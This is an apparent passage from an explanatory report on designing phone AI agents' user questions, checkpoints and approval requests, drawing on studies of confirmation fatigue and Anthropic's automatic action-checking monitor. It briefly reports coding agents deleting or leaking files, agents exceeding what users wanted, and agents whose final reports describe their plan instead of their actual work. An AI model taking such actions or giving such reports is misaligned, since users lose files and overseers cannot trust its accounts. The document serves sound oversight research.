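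A task took longer with Morae (129 seconds) than with Operator (87 seconds). Over nine tasks, the difference adds up to about six and a half minutes, or $3.85 at the earlier rate of $36 an hour. Participants completed 1.6 more tasks with Morae, so the extra time was worthwhile if a completed task was worth at least $2.40 to them. They probably spent some of that time comparing products, which people may not mind. Morae also gave them sound cues and better feedback than the other agents, so the pauses may not explain all of the improvement.

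One participant was comfortable letting the agent work alone but thought others would want more pauses, and suggested a setting to control this. Designers of phone agents should expect similar differences among sighted users, although nobody in these studies used Morae on a phone. Morae reads a web page's underlying code as well as a screenshot, and a phone agent that has only a screenshot may miss some options.

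### Filling the gaps in the dinner order

*ReInAgent* (Jia, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that keeps a list of the details a task needs. Before opening an app, the agent fills in what it can from the instruction and asks the user for the rest. It adds to the list when a new screen requires a choice, such as the size of a drink. If the screen contradicts something on the list, for example because the drink costs more than the user's budget, the agent reports the conflict and asks what to change.

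An agent that could ask its user questions and had some written advice on how to use each app completed 82% of its shopping, food and travel tasks, including 14 of 15 food orders. An agent with the same advice that couldn't ask questions completed 57%. Jia and colleagues chose tasks with missing or conflicting details, which favored the agent that could ask. That agent still overlooked two of the seven conflicts in the food orders.

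For the dinner errand, the list could look like this:

| What the agent needs | Where to find it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery app | Past orders | Uses the usual one |
| Home or office | Past evening orders | Switches to home and shows the address at checkout |
| Allergies | The user or the guests | Asks |
| The cuisine | Past orders, but only for the user's own taste | Asks, with Thai as the suggestion |
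| How spicy | Past orders, but only for the user's own taste | Asks on the same form, with "medium" selected |
| Who can deliver by seven for under $60 | The app | Looks it up |
| Whether a set meal feeds four | The menu | Looks it up |
| Whether to keep the $8 spring rolls | The instruction, which sets the limit at $60 | Removes them |
| Whether to start the free trial | The user's permission | Leaves it alone, since dinner doesn't require it |
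| Whether to pay $55 | The user's permission | Asks at checkout |

Past orders are most useful for habits that don't depend on the guests. If 19 of the user's last 20 evening orders went to their home, tonight's probably should too, and the user can correct the address at checkout if not.

The agent can infer little about what the three guests like from the user's order history, even if the user has ordered Thai food 12 times out of 20. The log may also show that the user avoids peanuts, but a guest may be unable to eat them even if the log doesn't mention it. The agent should therefore ask about allergies unless it already has reliable information for everyone at the table.

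Combining questions on one form makes more of them worth asking. When the user is busy in another app, three separate questions cost $1.32 at the earlier figure of $0.44 each, while one form with all three costs $0.64.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that "medium" is the wrong spice level, and that a mistake would spoil $1 worth of enjoyment. Asking saves $0.30 on average, which is less than the $0.44 cost of interrupting the user. If the user already has a form open, adding the question to it costs only $0.10, so it is worth including.

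Morae automatically creates a form for details missing from a request. If someone asks for the fastest flight but leaves out the date, ticket type and class, it shows buttons or text fields for all three together, with any defaults. A phone agent could do the same for a dinner with guests, with a text field for allergies and buttons for cuisine and spice. It should leave the allergy field empty, because a prefilled "none" would be a guess about the guests' health.

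The best time to show this form is right after the user gives the instruction. They are still looking at the phone, so three answers cost only $0.30. But the agent hasn't searched yet, and if it then finds that no Thai restaurant can deliver by seven, it has to interrupt the user again, at a cost of $0.44. Waiting until after the search costs $0.34 more than asking at once, so asking at once is cheaper unless the chance of needing a second question is above about 77%. The form can lower that chance by asking for a second choice of cuisine.

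The agent shouldn't ask for permission to pay on this form. It doesn't yet know the restaurant, the dishes or the total, so the user would be approving an order that hasn't been decided.

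## Placing checkpoints in a long task

An agent that has all the user's answers can still make mistakes on its way to the checkout page. If it gets each step right 87.5% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes eight steps without a mistake in about 34% of its runs (0.875⁸). The first mistake tends to come early, since it can only happen at step 8 if the previous seven steps went well. In 63% of the runs that fail, the first mistake happens by the end of step 4.

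A *checkpoint* is a planned pause for the user to check the work so far. A designer can place one after every step, only at the end, or at a few points along the way.

### How people find an agent's mistakes

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou and colleagues began by observing eight people supervising agents such as Manus and ChatGPT agent. Each person had five tasks: planning a trip, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The participants checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the others.

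Most of them handled mistakes in the same four stages:

1. *Confirmation*: they compared the result with what they had asked for.
2. *Diagnosis*: if it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake.
3. *Correction*: they told the agent how to fix it.
4. *Redo*: they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step on.

All 40 runs included a confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis, and 33 to correction. Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. Six of them still didn't know when to look, even though they could take control at any time.

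The most frequent mistake was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and what had happened on the screen. In one travel booking, the list recorded a click on July 4, but the calendar showed July 9. In the pizza task, the agent reported adding items that weren't in the final cart. A checkpoint should therefore show the user the cart itself, not just the agent's description of it.

In five runs, people failed to identify a mistake. Two of these were hotel bookings, where it was hard to say what counted as wrong. One agent, for example, picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

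### Calculating where to pause

Zhou and colleagues turned the four stages into a model that places checkpoints to minimize the expected time to a correct result. They assume that a result is clearly right or wrong, that the user reviews steps in order, that one mistake spoils every later step, and that once the user approves a step, everything up to that point is right.

Let sₖ be the chance that the agent gets step k right if all the earlier steps were right. Suppose the user has checked the work up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. Then:

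- S(i, j) = sᵢ₊₁ × … × sⱼ is the chance that all the new steps are right.
- F(i, m) = sᵢ₊₁ × … × sₘ₋₁ × (1 − sₘ) is the chance that the first mistake is at step m.
- M(i) is the lowest expected time from step i to the end, with the best choice of checkpoints.

If each stage takes the same time at every step, the expected time is

T(i, j) = confirm + S(i, j) M(j) + Σ F(i, m) [(m − i) diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) redo + M(m − 1)]

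where the sum runs over every new step m, from i + 1 to j. The user always spends time confirming. If the work is right, the agent carries on from step j. If not, the user inspects the new steps up to the first mistake and explains the correction, and the agent redoes the work from there to step j. The calculation then continues from the last step known to be right, m − 1. The full model also lets the times differ from step to step.

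M(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible next checkpoints j. The software finds it by starting at the end of the task, where the remaining time is zero, and working backward. It can leave out the correction time, because the user has to explain each mistake wherever the checkpoints are.

The paper's example has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. If the user has checked step 4, only step 5 remains, and finishing takes 1.5 units on average. If the user has checked step 3, the agent could pause after both step 4 and step 5, which takes 3.1 units, or only after step 5, which takes 2.4, so it should skip the pause after step 4. Repeating this comparison for each earlier step, working backward, gives the rest of the table.

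| Last step known to be right | Best next checkpoint | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
| Step 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| Step 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| Step 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.5 |

The agent should therefore pause after steps 2 and 5. The row for step 1 matters only if the user finds at the first checkpoint that step 2 went wrong. In that case, the agent redoes step 2 and next pauses after step 3. This schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These figures exclude the first run through the steps and the time for corrections, which are the same in all three cases.

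The best number of checkpoints depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. For a 16-step image-editing task, the model places a checkpoint after nearly every step when each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, and only at the end when each succeeds 99% of the time. It places checkpoints closer together within a stretch of unreliable steps, and further apart when confirming takes longer or the agent can redo its work quickly.

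### Testing the schedule on 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their checkpoint schedules with a single check at the end. Each of the 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and cooked in Overcooked in 16. The researchers set the checkpoints using per-step success rates of 87.5%, 91% and 93%, respectively. Participants did each task twice, once with the scheduled checkpoints and once with only the final check. The content differed between the two runs, but the agent made its mistake at the same point.

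| Task | Checking only at the end | Chosen checkpoints | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 273 seconds | 225 seconds | 17% |
| Image editing | 233 seconds | 216 seconds | 7% |
| Overcooked | 314 seconds | 265 seconds | 16% |
| Overall | 265 seconds | 229 seconds | 13.54% |

The chosen checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early in the task and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the task took 4.5% longer with the checkpoints, because the earlier checks had found nothing and there was little work to redo.

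In the survey afterwards, 39 participants (81%) preferred the chosen checkpoints, seven preferred checking at the end and two had no preference. Most disagreed that the extra pauses disrupted them. Each confirmation took 38% less time on average, since people had fewer steps to think about.

These results show that some checks along the way can be better than none, but participants didn't try any other schedule. The researchers instead simulated schedules with randomly placed checkpoints, at frequencies from about one per task to one per step. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best of these, so choosing roughly the right number of checkpoints seems to matter more than placing them exactly. However, the simulation used the model's own assumptions, so it can't test whether they are realistic.

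### What the time comparison leaves out

Extra checks only add delay in a run without mistakes, and the main comparison seems to exclude such runs. Its statistics imply 144 pairs of runs, which matches 48 people each doing three tasks with mistakes. Each person also did one run without a mistake, but with only one kind of checking, so that run had no pair.

At the success rates used to set the schedules, about a third of real runs would have no mistakes. Checkpoints would save 36 seconds per run in the other two-thirds, so they would still be worthwhile unless they added more than about 70 seconds to a run without mistakes. If each step were 99% reliable, 92% of eight-step runs would have no mistakes, and adding three seconds to each of those runs would cancel the saving. A designer should therefore recalculate the schedule whenever the agent improves.

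Where the experiment put the mistakes may have had the opposite effect. In a 12-step task with a 91% chance of success at each step, the first mistake falls in the first four steps in 46% of failed runs and in the last four in only 22%. If the experiment spread its mistakes more evenly, it understated the saving in failed runs.

Most of the measured time is waiting, since the agent's work takes up 78% of the average run. Seven runs at the reported average would take about 29 minutes, but sessions lasted only about 15, so the totals probably include some waiting that participants didn't sit through.

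This matters on a phone, where the user can do something else while the agent works. Redoing a step then takes little of their time, but each extra checkpoint interrupts them. In the phone logs discussed earlier, users lost about 34 seconds when they switched to another app and back, so one extra switch would cancel nearly all of the 36 seconds saved.

The model also counted only lost time, so it treated a wrong dinner that the user discovers after paying as a few more minutes of work, although the user might also lose $30.

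Finally, the model assumes that users recognize a mistake when they see the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft, for three tasks at once. In one task, adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart, one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In another task, the agent guessed the youth ticket price for an aquarium in six runs, and only three of the participants noticed.

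*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of everyday AI use with 12 participants, reports that people may not realize how little they are checking.

Missed mistakes are a particular problem for this model because it assumes that everything before an approved checkpoint is correct. If the user overlooks a wrong address at the first checkpoint, they will later look for the problem only in the steps after it. The last check before payment should therefore cover the whole order, including parts the user has already approved.

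### Steps that cannot be undone

The model assumes the agent can redo a bad step. The agent can't fix a payment or a sent message by redoing it, so a checkpoint after such a step comes too late, even if it fits the schedule. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions as future work.

A designer can add mandatory pauses without changing the formula. The agent must pause immediately before every step it can't undo, even if its estimated reliability is 99%. Each stretch between these pauses becomes a separate task with a check at its end, and the formula determines whether to add more checks within it.

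The agent can reduce mandatory pauses by leaving the steps that require them until last. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts and trial runs where the task allows. A full shopping cart, for example, can serve as a draft of an order.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar safeguard called an action guard. The developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. A click might be irreversible, so a separate model decides whether to ask. In the paper's study with 12 people, which included the pizza order, six thought the agent didn't need approval to add items to the cart. Four supported requiring approval for high-risk actions such as payment.

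The check should also use current information, because prices and delivery times can change while the agent works. *EnvOS* (2026) describes a test in which a detail changed without notice while a computer-use agent was working. The agent succeeded in all ten runs when the final review page showed the updated information, and in none when it didn't. In this test the agent did the review itself, but a user looking at an old screenshot would have the same problem. A phone agent should reload the checkout page before asking for approval, and ask again if the total changes afterwards.

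### Approving a plan before the work begins

The earliest checkpoint comes before the first step, when the agent has only a plan. Magentic-UI writes its plan as a short list of instructions in ordinary language. The user can edit the list and must accept it before the agent starts. If the agent later needs a new plan, it asks for approval again.

A misunderstanding is easiest to fix in the plan, before the agent has done any work that it would have to redo. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a laptop charger and knows that only the manufacturer sells it. If the plan includes searching Amazon, the user can change that step. Seven of their 12 participants edited plans to add preferences. Three found it excessive to have to approve the revised plan after requesting a change.

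But a plan can look right and still fail. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms, booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action as the assistant worked, some could do both and some neither.

Three of the six plans had flaws. Among participants who couldn't edit them, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce the right result. Editing helped with a currency exchange, where the plan had combined two transactions into one step. Nobody got the right result with the original plan, while 10% to 13% did after editing. But editing also damaged good plans. The alarm plan was already correct, and its success rate fell from 89–95% to 75–82% when people could change it.

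Checking the agent's actions helped more consistently, although the gain was statistically clear in only one task, planning a trip. In that task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 23% of participants who could correct its actions got a correct result, compared with 3% to 6% of those who couldn't.

Of the 717 runs in which the plan had the top rating, 235 still went wrong, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. The assistant used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so these failure rates are out of date. People's trouble spotting plausible but flawed plans is less likely to disappear with a better model.

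Agents also depart from their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans with logged actions in 2,646 sessions with coding agents. On average, the agents left 27.7% of their planned steps undone. This wasn't necessarily bad, since sessions with more departures were no more likely to need human correction later. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A user who compares the report with the approved plan may therefore overestimate how closely the agent followed the plan.

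Phone errands are usually shorter than coding sessions, and their agents may depart from their plans less often. A dinner plan still can't account for a dish that sells out or a $9 fee that appears in the cart. *Waypoint* (2026), which describes a planning tool for coding agents, also points out that a list of steps doesn't show which ones rest on guesses. For example, the step "Order a set meal for four" doesn't show that the agent has only guessed that nobody has an allergy.

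When the agent is ordering dinner, the opening form described in the previous section is more useful than a list of taps to approve, because the user has little reason to care whether the agent opens the menu before or after checking the delivery time.

### Checkpoints in the dinner errand

The agent can undo the first eight steps of the errand, but step 9 places the order, so there must be a checkpoint just before it. The remaining question is whether to add another one earlier.

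Suppose each of the eight steps is 95% reliable and the user is watching. As in the image-editing simulation, confirming takes ten seconds, inspecting a step takes three, and redoing one takes ten. With one check before payment, checking and repairs take an expected 38 seconds in the model. Adding a check after step 4 lowers this to 37 seconds, too small a gain to justify another request.

If redoing each step took a minute, the best spacing under the model would be a check about every two steps. But few users would watch such a slow agent, and once they turn to another app, they mind waiting less and interruptions more. A single check before payment is then better.

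| Pause | What the user does | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Answers the questions about allergies, cuisine and spice | The answers affect the restaurant and the dishes |
| Before step 9 | Checks the restaurant, dishes, address, arrival time and $55 total | The agent can't reliably undo the order |
| At step 10 | Enters the bank's security code | The agent must not handle the code |

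The delivery address might be worth checking earlier, because it determines which restaurants the app shows. If the user finds at checkout that the address is wrong, the agent has to redo steps 3 to 8, which takes about a minute. Confirming it on the opening form takes about ten seconds, which saves a waiting user time on average if the chance of error is above about 17%. For someone who sends 19 of every 20 evening orders home, the agent can wait until checkout to confirm the address.

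A tight deadline can also justify another checkpoint. If the user asked at ten past six instead of a quarter to six, the food would arrive at about seven, and a mistake found at checkout would make dinner late. The agent should then show the user the restaurant at step 5, before filling the cart.

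## How repeated requests wear down attention

A check before payment prevents a wrong order only if the user reads it. On the first evening, they may read every line of the checkout page. By the thirtieth, after 29 correct orders, they may tap "Yes" as soon as the request appears and miss that dinner is going to the office instead of their home. *Confirmation fatigue* is this decline in attention as requests repeat. It lowers the asking formula's catch rate, q, which the earlier examples mostly set at 100% or 50% for convenience.

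### Habituation and complacency

*Habituation* is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* how it affects on-screen warnings. When someone first sees a warning, their brain forms a mental model of it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If they look alike, the person relies on the model and looks less closely at the screen. A request that always has the same layout and the same two buttons easily matches the model, even when the address in it has changed.

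Repetition can greatly reduce attention. In one earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed. In another, the share of people who noticed a change fell to a third when a dialog was shown more often.

*Automation complacency* means checking a system less as it proves reliable. It depends on the agent's record, not on how the request looks. Someone who has found no mistakes in 29 orders has good reason to expect none in the next. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) relate this to the "irony of automation", which Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to step in when it fails. A user who hasn't opened the delivery app for months may not remember that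 fees are usually $4, so a $9 fee doesn't stand out.

As an agent improves, its requests can become less useful because the user grows complacent. Suppose an agent's chance of getting a $30 order wrong falls from 5% to 1%, but the user comes to trust it and catches only 30% of its errors instead of 80%. The average loss that gets past the user falls only from 30 cents to 21 cents. The request used to prevent an average of $1.20 in losses and now prevents 9 cents, less than the ten cents it costs to answer.

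Changing how a request looks may counter habituation but does little about complacency, because the user still expects the order to be right. Asking less often should also reduce habituation, since attention partly recovers after a break.

### Android's permission screens

Researchers studied both problems on phones long before phones had AI agents. Older versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, reports two studies from 2011, an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 others. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Among the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know the permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

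This is weak evidence of fatigue, because the researchers didn't follow anyone over time. People may have ignored the screen from the start because they didn't understand it.

Later versions of Android ask the user for permission when an app first needs access to something, such as the user's location. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, recorded how apps used such data on 36 people's phones. At least 80% of participants would have liked to block at least one request. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera and colleagues followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. Participants wanted to block 60% of the app requests they were asked about.

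People who get one request a day evidently don't approve everything. But these participants lost nothing by refusing, because the phone didn't act on their answers and no app stopped working, whereas a user who refuses an agent's dinner order still has to arrange dinner.

The same study tested a model that learned from each person's past decisions and asked them only when its prediction was uncertain. The model matched their wishes 96.8% of the time. If Android instead applied a person's first answer to all later requests of the same kind, it would match their wishes 84% of the time and involve them more.

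The most useful experiment for designers of phone agents is a three-week trial by Vance and colleagues with 102 students. Every weekday, the students downloaded three apps to their own phones and ranked them, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The store showed each app's permissions before installation. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. The students passed a quiz on these rules before starting. They saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day, and about 37% of the warnings included a forbidden permission.

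| | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warnings that changed their appearance | 87% | 76% |

Both groups had the same task and the same rules, so the final difference of 21 percentage points suggests habituation. The other 11 points of the decline occurred even when the appearance changed, and could come from complacency, since nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, or from boredom with a daily chore.

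Vance and colleagues also showed security warnings to 15 people in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Areas of the brain that process images responded less each time a warning reappeared. Participants also looked at fewer points in each warning, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. They saw 160 warnings a day, far more than anyone would see on a phone, so the scans help explain the decline in attention but don't show how fast it would happen in daily life.

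### Warnings that people heed

Web browsers provide evidence that people don't ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake websites designed to steal passwords).

Chrome users clicked through a different warning 70% of the time. This warning appears when the browser can't verify a website's security certificate, often because the site is badly configured rather than because of an attack. It shows one of several reasons, and users clicked through most often and fastest when it showed the most common one.

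| Reason given in Chrome's warning | Share of these warnings | Users who clicked through | Time within which about half the click-throughs came |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untrusted organization issued the certificate | 56% | 82% | 1.7 seconds |
| The certificate belongs to another site | 25% | 63% | 2.2 seconds |
| The certificate has expired | 18% | 57% | 2.7 seconds |

Firefox users clicked through 33% of certificate warnings, a smaller share than Chrome users did. Fatigue may explain part of the gap, because Chrome asked again on every visit while Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site's certificate. The wording of the warnings and the mix of sites also differed, and Akhawe and Felt couldn't separate these effects.

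Almost all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, and most people followed them. A phone agent's requests are more like the certificate warnings, because most of them appear when nothing is wrong.

### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

The largest recent test of whether people catch an agent's dangerous actions involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests.

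That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were fine. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they don't agree to everything. Still, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

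To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had to know which commands were dangerous, so it planted them in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to what Anthropic calls a "clearly dangerous command". The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

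The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
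| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the automatic check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught. A tired human reviewer is a poor backup for the check because both tend to miss the same commands.

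Anthropic doesn't list the trial's commands or define "clearly dangerous". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* comes closest to a definition by describing the actions that the check blocks by default, which include destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security, using passwords or code that the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review on shared systems. If the commands came from these categories, the check had an advantage over the testers, because only its instructions described what to look for.

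Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop fits confirmation fatigue, but fatigue during the session can't be the main reason they caught so few, because they missed most of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from their usual work, failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

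Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users had chosen between the two themselves, and those who approved commands by hand may have had riskier projects.

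Anthropic sells the product it tested. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, particularly its claim that the check stops prompt injection.

### How the automatic check works

The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence it. A fast first stage flags anything that might be dangerous, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reviews only the flagged actions and reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%.

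Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A phone agent could make the same mistake at step 8 of the dinner errand if it treated the $60 limit as consent to a subscription that starts with a free trial.

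When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. People may pay more attention to requests when they are rarer, but Anthropic hasn't published how often people catch harmful actions in the requests that remain. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

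A phone agent would need a check that can judge taps on a screen, which is harder than judging a written command. MobileGrail, the small model described earlier, caught 76% of violations on phone recordings and stepped in too early 5% of the time. Both figures are worse than those for Anthropic's check, but a 76% catch rate would still be far better than the testers'.

### When users turn the requests off

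Tired users can also stop the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of these cases.

In 80 of the 105 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there was no request to read. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Six reports involved both problems, so an uninformative request was the only problem with the review in 25.

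The figure of 105 is therefore weak evidence of how often people read a clear request and miss the danger. It also doesn't show how common such damage is, because people post about disasters and not about the thousands of sessions in which nothing happened. But it does show how a designer who asks too often can end up with a catch rate of zero. Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of requests per session. One user turned off an agent's protection against deleting files so the agent could remove duplicates, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

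### A game with 409,000 decisions

In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, players missed a third of the threats on average.

Players did best on obviously destructive commands, missing 12%, but they missed 35% of commands that read passwords and other files the task didn't need. The most frequently missed threat looked like a routine command to run a script. Players approved it 65% of the time, even though the game's log, just above the request, showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Users could make the same mistake with a request that reads "Place this order for $55?" if the wrong address appears only on the page behind it.

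Some players avoided threats by refusing nearly everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. In 59% of cases, players blocked one harmless command that changed where the agent downloaded software from.

A game played by volunteers is a poor guide to daily use. The players knew they were being tested, had only a short time, and could lose only points. About 34% of the commands were threats, while a real agent might produce one threat in hundreds of commands. In every group of players, the share of missed threats fell at first and rose again near the end. This could be fatigue, but Wauters points out that players may also have rushed as time ran out.

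When about a third of the requests were bad, the game's players caught 66% of the threats, and Vance's students rejected between 55% and 87% of the risky apps. When only one request in a session was bad, Anthropic's testers caught it 14% of the time. People may look harder when they expect to find a bad request, as the idea of complacency predicts. But the tasks, people and stakes also differed, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

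### From coding agents to phones

Someone ordering dinner would probably have a higher catch rate than 13.6%. Claude Code users could face dozens or hundreds of requests in a day, while the dinner errand has one confirmation request. Someone who gives a phone agent a few errands a day would see about as many requests as the students did. "$55, delivered to the office" is also much easier to understand than a line of code, and phone users have their own money at stake.

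Other differences make mistakes on a phone harder to catch. Anthropic's testers missed commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous, whereas a phone agent's typical mistake looks ordinary, such as the wrong dish, address or time. The agent's request may arrive while the user is writing a message, and it competes with other notifications. Android users got nearly 26 of these a day in a study of 40,191 people that Vance and colleagues cite. If the agent gets 99% of orders right, users will also see far fewer mistakes than the students did, which encourages complacency.

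None of these experiments measured the catch rate for a phone agent's requests. The students' catch rates come closest but are probably too high for a reliable agent, because the students had a list of what to reject and found something on it every day. A designer should therefore test a decision with a wide range of catch rates.

### How fatigue changes the asking threshold

The table applies the asking threshold, c/(qL), to the $30 order and the ten-cent request from the earlier examples.

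| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Asking threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | A perfect reviewer | 0.33% |
| 87% | Students at the start of the trial | 0.38% |
| 55% | Students after three weeks of identical warnings | 0.61% |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | 2.5% |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 6.7% |

An agent with a 5% chance of getting the order wrong should ask in every case but the last. An agent with a 1% chance should ask only if the user catches at least a third of the mistakes.

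If users miss many of the agent's mistakes when asked to approve its actions, and a mistake could cause a severe loss, such as a transfer of the user's savings, the agent has a reason to let the user do that step themselves rather than to ask less often.

The share of mistakes a user catches also depends on how often the agent asks, so asking about small risks can make the user less likely to catch costly mistakes. Suppose an agent will take ten actions, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. A mistake would cost $200 on one action and $2 on each of the other nine. Using invented catch rates, suppose the user pays attention and catches 80% of mistakes when the agent asks only about the $200 action, but catches 50% when it asks about all ten.

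- Asking about the large one saves 0.8 × 5% × $200, or $8.00 on average.
- Asking about all ten saves 0.5 × 5% × $218, or $5.45.

The nine extra requests prevent $0.45 of small losses, but they let through another $3.00 of the large loss and cost the user $0.90 in time. After subtracting the time spent answering, one request is worth $7.90 and ten together are worth $4.45.

In this example, the small requests would not be worth making even without fatigue, since each would prevent only eight cents of losses at a cost of ten. But if the small mistakes cost $4 each, a request prevents 16 cents of losses at a catch rate of 80%, so by the formula, all ten actions are worth asking about. Asking about all ten lowers the catch rate to 50%, however, and the requests are then worth $4.90 in total after subtracting the cost of the user's time, $3.00 less than the single request. Applying the formula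 to one action at a time gives the wrong answer here because it ignores how each request lowers the catch rate for the others.

A designer can add this effect to the formula. Let S be the total expected loss, the sum of pL, that the user's other requests protect against, and let d be the fall in the catch rate caused by one more request. The extra request is worthwhile if

(q − d)pL > c + dS

The term dS is the hidden cost of the request. In the example, nine requests lower the catch rate by 30 percentage points, or about 3.3 points each. S is at least $10, so each extra request has a hidden cost of at least 33 cents, more than three times the visible cost of ten cents.

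The trial with students gives a rough estimate of d. Each student saw about 71 warnings over the three weeks, and the catch rate for identical warnings fell by 32 percentage points, or about 0.45 points per warning. If the user's next 20 requests each protect against an expected loss of $1.50, S is $30, and one more request has a hidden cost of 0.45% of $30, or about 14 cents. This estimate assumes a steady decline with no recovery, although the students partly recovered after a day without warnings.

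Too much suspicion can also do harm. For users who sometimes refuse correct actions, the earlier formula gives a threshold of (c + rV)/(qL + rV), where r is the chance of a wrongful refusal and V is what the user loses by it. If a user catches 90% of mistakes but also refuses 10% of correct orders, each worth $10 to them, the threshold is 3.9%. That is higher than the 2.5% for a user who catches only 13.6% of mistakes but never refuses a correct order. Making every request look alarming to restore attention may therefore make the result worse.

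### What approval is still good for

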